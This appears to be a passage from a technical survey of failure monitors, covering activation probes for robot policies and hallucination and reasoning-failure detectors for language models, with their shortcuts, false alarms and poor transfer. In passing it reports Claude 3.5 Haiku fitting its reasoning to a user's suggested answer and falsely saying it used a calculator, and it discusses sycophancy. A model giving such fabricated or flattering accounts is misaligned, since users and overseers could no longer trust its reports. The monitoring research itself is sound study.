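The probe may also use elapsed time as a shortcut. When no drop, wrong grip or lack of progress occurs, the failure time is the end of the episode, so the positive steps are the last ones. A monitor that only counted steps would find them. Comparing the probe with a step counter would show how much this matters.

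Mahato and Ren say a stronger test would use new starting positions and seeds, and people would check the automatic failure times. Researchers would fix the warning period in advance, because the original probe was trained with a 20-step period but tested with a 15-step one. They would set the alarm threshold on separate episodes, then measure false alarms, missed failures and how much time a warning leaves to act. They would also compare the probe with monitors that use only the camera image, to find out whether the activations add anything.

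### Rare failures and false alarms

Even without these problems, a warning score with an AUROC of 0.972 can produce many false alarms when failures are rare. Unlike AUROC, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) depends on how common failures are.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 steps are close to a failure. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a score with an AUROC of 0.972 could catch about 85 per cent of those steps while flagging 5 per cent of the others. That would give 255 correct alarms and 485 false ones, so the precision would be 34 per cent. If only 30 steps were close to a failure, the precision would fall to about 5 per cent, even though the AUROC would be the same. The step-length score for illegal Othello moves has the same weakness.

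The AUPRC in the table is the area under a curve that plots precision against the share of positive steps caught. A random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the fraction of all steps that are positive, so 0.352 can be far better than chance while many alarms are still false.

Mahato and Ren also tried the probe as an actual alarm on episodes with unaltered images. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of steps in such episodes scored below it. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted for three steps, during which the robot received a dummy action. No new warning could begin for the next five steps. The probe still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode.

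Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many episodes with unaltered images also ended in failure. The researchers counted the warnings on the same episodes they had used to set the threshold, so the rate on new episodes could be different. Warnings were active for only 2.63 per cent of the steps, but a low rate per step can still mean several interruptions per task.

### Learning from failures or only from successes

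Two other monitors limit false alarms per episode rather than per step. Both compare a score with a threshold that changes over time. They set the threshold from successful episodes using *conformal prediction*, which ensures that at most a chosen share of new successful episodes, say 5 per cent, ever triggers an alarm. The guarantee assumes that the new episodes come from the same conditions as the ones used to set the threshold.

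In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained FAIL-Detect's scores only on successful demonstrations. Their preferred score uses a network that turns each of the robot's observations into a set of numbers. For familiar observations, these numbers approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The score is the sum of their squares, so it should be high for unfamiliar observations.

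Another version trains one network on successful demonstrations to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. A large difference between their outputs then suggests an unfamiliar situation.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best warning score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose a score in advance.

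The false alarms show that the method detects unfamiliar conditions, even when the robot succeeds. In one test, a robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most of the scores became much less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful episode.

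Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions helped, but those successes have to be collected first. Xu and colleagues add that many of the flagged episodes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Counting them as failures would change the specification, and some of the false alarms would become correct warnings.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the last layer of a vision-language-action model. It learns from both failed and successful episodes, which are labeled only by whether they succeeded, not by when they went wrong. In one version, a small network turns the activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the sum of these numbers so far. Training raises the score in failed episodes and lowers it in successful ones.

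The tests used tasks left out of the monitor's training. For example, in a LIBERO set of ten tasks, seven were used for training and the other three for testing. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful episodes. The first three columns show LIBERO results, and the fourth shows results from a different simulator, SimplerEnv.

| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 (SimplerEnv) | Average |
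|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed version | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Distance to stored activations | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| FAIL-Detect's preferred score, refitted | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Imitation of a random network, refitted | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

SAFE had the best average, but its advantage came mainly from OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. For π0-FAST, simply comparing distances to stored activations from successful and failed episodes worked better than SAFE. The 0.73 for OpenVLA is a more realistic guide to performance on new tasks than the 0.972 from Mahato and Ren, although Mahato and Ren ranked single steps and SAFE ranked whole episodes.

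Every method in the table was fitted using failures, so the table doesn't show how much failure examples help. For this comparison, the researchers fitted each FAIL-Detect score twice, once on successes and once on failures, and used the difference. A direct test would run the original FAIL-Detect and SAFE on the same episodes, with thresholds set to allow the same number of false alarms.

Failure examples also help only if they resemble the failures that occur later. The failures *SAFE* illustrates include missed grasps, unstable movements and objects slipping from the gripper. A robot that ignores its instruction and smoothly carries out the scene's usual task shows none of these signs. FAIL-Detect's preferred score would probably miss the error, because it is computed only from the camera images and the robot's state, and both would look like those in a successful demonstration. SAFE might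 detect the error, since the instruction can affect the activations it uses, but it would probably need training on failures of this kind.

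## Language models given unknown names, false premises and conflicting documents

Some questions call for a response other than a direct answer. If a user asks about an invented person, a language model should reply that it has no information about anyone by that name. If a question assumes something false, the model should correct the assumption. If a question leaves out a fact the answer depends on, the model should request it.

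The correct behaviour is harder to specify when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, because it depends on the task. If a user asks for a summary, the model should report the document's contents, even if they are wrong. If the user asks what is true, the model should point out the conflict.

Most of the experiments below used models released between 2023 and 2025. These experiments help explain how right and wrong responses arise, but they don't measure how often the leading models of 2026 give each kind.

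### Features for known and unknown names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it named pickleball. The name of a sport usually follows such words, so guessing one is a reasonable prediction. When they asked the same model, as a chat assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

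Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signal behind this difference. They asked Gemma 2, a family of open models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

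They scored each feature by the difference between the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features, they calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked features by their lowest score of the four. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

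The top "unknown" feature responded to the misspelt name "Michael Joordan", to "20 Angry Men" as a film title and to "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles song. These combine familiar parts, so the feature doesn't respond only to rare words.

The researchers then tested whether the features affect refusals. They added the direction of the unknown-name feature to the activations of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, at the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. With this change, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

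In another test, they prevented the model from writing to the unknown-name direction by replacing every weight matrix W that writes to its main activations with W − W·dᵀ·d, where d is that direction as a row vector of length 1. Refusals fell sharply. For comparison, they added random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In a question about a known person, certain heads carry facts from the name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name feature increased it.

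These interventions show that the features can change what the model does. But the additions were around twice the usual size of the activations, so they don't show how much the features contribute in ordinary use.

### Refusal by default and the half-familiar name

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how features contribute to an output word. Features that respond to almost any chat with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. Refusal therefore seems to be the model's default, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. These known-name features activate for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin.

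When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

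This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

On the Karpathy question, several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than on the Michael Jordan question. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused. The familiar name alone had probably kept the model from refusing before.

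As a simplification, suppose the model refuses when r, a measure of how familiar the name is, falls below 0.5. If r is 0 for Batkin, 0.6 for Karpathy and 1 for Jordan, the model refuses only the question about Batkin. It would attempt any question about Karpathy, whether or not it had the answer, because r depends only on the name. Raising the threshold enough to stop the model from naming the wrong paper for Karpathy would also block questions about him that it can answer. A better rule would need a measure of whether the model knows the particular fact.

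Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. They left out questions that the model refused, and they dropped basketball players altogether because it refused almost all questions about them. They read the activations after the question and before the answer. One feature predicted whether the answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but would still mean missing many errors or raising many false alarms. In ordinary text, the feature responds to passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

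### False and missing premises

A question about an invented player contains a false premise because it assumes that the player exists. False premises can also involve only familiar names, as in "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" The model should answer that she won two, and could add the years, 1903 and 1911.

The default refusal might not help here. The Transformer Circuits Thread article reports that the "can't answer" features also respond when the assistant corrects or questions a premise. But if Curie's name strongly activates the known-name features, they may suppress the correction as they suppressed the refusal for Karpathy. This remains a prediction, because the article's interventions on these features used questions about names.

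A false premise can also be a user's claim about the answer. In another of the article's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a problem containing the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one, although at most one of the suggestions could have been right.

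Suppressing the features for the suggested answer, for the number 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, which confirmed that the suggestion had shaped the calculation. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the model found the correct root whatever the user suggested. Both prompts contained a claim that could be false, but the claim determined the result only when the model couldn't do the calculation itself.

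The cosine problem also shows what can happen when a model lacks something it needs to answer. When given no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and apparently guessed. It should have explained that it could not compute the value.

A problem with a missing premise omits a fact needed to solve it. For example, if a train leaves at noon and travels 120 miles, its arrival time depends on its speed, which the problem doesn't give. A model that answers "two o'clock" has assumed that the train travels at 60 miles an hour. Models might be more likely to make such assumptions when a problem looks like a textbook exercise, because those usually give every number the solution needs. A good test would pair each incomplete problem with a complete version, so that a model couldn't score well by always asking for more information.

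Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is one form of *sycophancy*, and a monitor may need separate training examples to detect it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements. Probes trained on sycophantic falsehoods did not work on five other kinds of truth. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophantic falsehoods and the other kinds in base models than in chat models, so post-training seems to change how a model represents sycophantic falsehoods.

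### A document that contradicts the model's memory

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means finding documents relevant to a user's question and giving them to the model with the question. Suppose one document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model should answer "Sydney" if the user asks for the capital according to the document, but "Canberra" if the user simply asks for the capital, preferably with a note that the document is wrong. OpenAI's ranking of instructions doesn't settle such cases, because it covers whose instructions to obey rather than whose facts to use.

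The public collection RAGTruth uses the first specification. It contains almost 18,000 responses from six language models, with every passage that the supplied document does not support marked by people. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that the share of test responses with at least one such passage ranges from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4 to 55.8 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct. All six models date from 2023. The figures cover every kind of unsupported statement, so they do not measure how often a model answers from memory instead of from a conflicting document.

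ReDeEP is designed to detect cases where the model's memory overrides the document. It measures how strongly certain attention heads, which copy information from earlier text, attend to the document. It also measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's internal representation, on the assumption that these layers contribute remembered facts. The warning score is high when attention to the document is low and the contribution from memory is high.

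In principle, this score could predict which source the model will follow. But RAGTruth can't test this directly, because its labels show only whether the document supports an answer. An unsupported passage might come from memory, a misreading of the document, or a random guess.

A direct test would start with questions that the model answers correctly from memory. Researchers would change the relevant fact in a document, tell the model to answer from the document, and record whether its answer matches the document or its memory. Detecting the conflict and predicting the answer are separate tasks, because every altered document conflicts with the model's memory, whichever answer the model gives. A probe could therefore detect every conflict and still predict the answer no better than chance.

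### A detector that mostly recognised the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth more closely in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions, summarising text and writing text from structured data. The table gives ReDeEP's AUROC for each task and for all three together.

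| Model | Questions | Summaries | Text from data | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The result is better on the combined set than on any single task because the tasks have very different error rates. For Llama-2 7B, people found unsupported passages in 123 of the 150 test responses written from data, but in only 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries. A score that is high for every response written from data will do well on the combined set, even if it doesn't separate supported responses from unsupported ones within a task.

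Dubanowska and colleagues built such a rule. It labels every response written from data as a hallucination and every other response as sound. It correctly flags 123 of the 226 bad responses (54 per cent) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 good ones (12 per cent). For a detector with only two scores, the AUROC is (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

The two versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75 on the same model. Two earlier methods that train classifiers on activations had 0.70 and 0.71, no better than the rule. A linear probe also reached an AUROC of 1.00 at identifying the responses written from data, so the shortcut was easy to read from the activations. It may have come from the prompt format, since only this task supplied its data as JSON, a structured text format.

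The researchers next trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages of text. For Llama-2 7B, the AUROC was 0.52 for ReDeEP, 0.51 for a linear probe, and between 0.48 and 0.55 for three other detectors. ReDeEP has few settings, but these did not transfer well either. On a third collection, Dolly, it reached 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

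The researchers' choice of probes may have made transfer harder. For most of the detectors, they used the layer and settings that worked best on all RAGTruth tasks together, which favours probes that recognise the task. Another layer might have done worse on RAGTruth but better on SQuAD. Still, someone who had only RAGTruth would probably have made the same choice.

They recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, and training and testing it on different datasets. They also suggest working on narrower problems, such as determining whether the model has information about a particular name, instead of searching for a general hallucination detector.

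### What hidden states add in long reasoning

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and a monitor might warn when one has gone wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this idea on two sizes of Qwen3 with 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Each model produced 144,000 solutions. The main probe, a small transformer, read the model's activations at successive steps and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The researchers used separate problems of the same kind for training and testing.

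They compared the probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the written solution, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. They also fitted a regression that predicted the probe's score from five variables (the solution's length, the problem's difficulty and source, the answer's length and whether the answer was a number). To remove the influence of these variables, they kept only the part of the score that the regression could not predict. The table shows the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect solutions.

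| Predictor | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Eleven features of the text | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe, after removing five variables | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of what the probe could predict was therefore available from the text. The researchers had decided in advance to count a probe as using information in the activations only if its advantage was at least 0.05, and this probe's advantage was smaller. But adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, so the score contained some information that the text features lacked.

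The result of 0.72 or 0.73 also shows that the five variables don't explain everything. Removing them may be too strict, since hard problems are more likely to produce errors and a useful monitor may take difficulty into account. But a monitor that relies on difficulty or length could still fail on short, hard problems or long, easy ones.

Subhnil and colleagues then asked what kind of failure the probe detects. They stopped solutions at many points and had the model continue from each point several times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. They counted a solution as unrecoverable once the highest share at the current point or any later one fell to 0.1 or below. For example, if the shares at successive points are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0 and 0, the highest remaining shares are 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so the solution becomes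 unrecoverable at the fourth point.

This gives three kinds of failed solution: those that were unrecoverable from the start, those that became unrecoverable partway through, and those that remained recoverable to the end, so another attempt might succeed. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the probe missed, meaning it gave the answer at least a 50 per cent chance of being right.

| Failed solution | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
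|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72 | 80 |
| Became unrecoverable partway | 71 | 81 |
| Recoverable to the end | 49 | 47 |

The probe was best at catching failures that a second attempt might fix. For the larger model, differences in length, difficulty, answer position and initial chance of success didn't fully explain the gap between the last two rows. But another probe with a different training design reversed their order while reading the same activations, so the order depends partly on how the probe is trained.

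No single probe was better at finding the step where a solution became unrecoverable than a rule based only on the solution's length. The rule always picks a step at the same fraction of the solution, usually well past the middle. On the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9 per cent of cases, and a probe trained for this task did so in 46.3 per cent. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training scheme, which suggests that the activations contain a little information beyond length.

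Each point's label was estimated from 4 to 16 continuations, and the researchers think this noise may have hidden a stronger signal. They also stored some activations from earlier positions than intended. The negative result therefore applies only to these probes and measurements, and the activations might contain information that they did not detect.

### Probes that work on new data

The best results on new data come from probes with narrower targets or more varied training examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had several models write long answers about people, scientific topics and court cases, then used Claude with web search to label each name or other detail as supported or unsupported.

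On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted some of the model's weights reached 0.90. *Semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and required much more computation. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia answers, but training on short answers was not enough for long ones. Probes trained on one model could detect invented details in the output of others. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training labels covered only names and similar details.

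The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 per cent. In a test, the labelling system found 81 per cent of planted errors but wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, and the probes may also have learned some of the labelling system's biases.

Rathmayr and colleagues gave the document, question and answer to a second model and trained a linear probe on that model's activations. The probe can detect when an answer didn't follow the document, but it needs a finished answer, so it can't predict this in advance. Because it doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the answer, it also works with commercial models whose activations are not public.

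On RAGTruth, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 for four such second models. Task differences cannot explain all of this, because with the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, the probe reached 0.86 on questions, 0.84 on summaries and 0.88 on text from data. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the overall AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. When the researchers left one writing model's answers out of training and tested the probe on them, the AUROC changed by no more than about 0.02 on average.

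Without further training, they tested the probes on another collection, HaluEval. The ranges below cover the four second models.

| Task in HaluEval | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Questions | 0.84–0.94 |
| Dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64–0.70 |

This is much better than the near-chance transfer that Dubanowska and colleagues found, at least for questions. This may be partly because the probe averages the activations over the whole answer. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 from the second-last token alone. Limiting the number of directions the probe could use also reduced overfitting. But the two studies used different target collections, so we can't tell how much each choice helped.

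The probes had not been trained on dialogue, which could explain the weaker result there. But the AUROC still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, which were in their training data, so tasks with the same name can evidently differ enough between collections to worsen a probe's performance.

The Qwen2.5 14B probe's F1 score at the default alarm threshold was only 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about one in ten of which contained unsupported passages. Its AUROC remained above 0.8 for both models, so its ranking was still useful, but a user would need to choose a new threshold.

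Other studies of transfer disagree. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained probes on small sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B. A probe trained on the trivia collection TriviaQA scored 0.87 on biomedical questions. The biomedical probe had the best score on its own collection, 0.97, but transferred worst, scoring only 0.63 and 0.65 on the two others.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested five models in six subject areas and concluded that hallucination neurons differ between subjects. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two collections and tested them on a third. The results were mostly poor, which the paper suggested was due to differences in answer format and type of error.

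Probes transfer more easily when only the prompt changes. *HACK* (2025) studied cases in which a model has the right answer available but gives a wrong one under certain prompts. Probes trained with one kind of prompt lost less than 5 per cent of their performance on another. This result is encouraging for a monitor that must handle new wording, but the comparison doesn't cover new subjects or a different cause of error.

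Probes for the truth of simple statements depend heavily on their training examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on statements without the word "not" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes consistently ranked false statements above true ones.

A probe trained only on statements such as "Paris is in France" could learn whether the statement is true or whether the place and country belong together. These two rules agree on every training example but disagree on "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers also worked on negated statements, but performance on the original statements had been nearly perfect since layer 4 and so gave no reason to prefer a later layer.

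*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a similar reversal for one type of lie, where a probe scored 0.28 on other kinds of truth. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. So the activations contain a direction that works for all of them, though training on a single kind may not find it.
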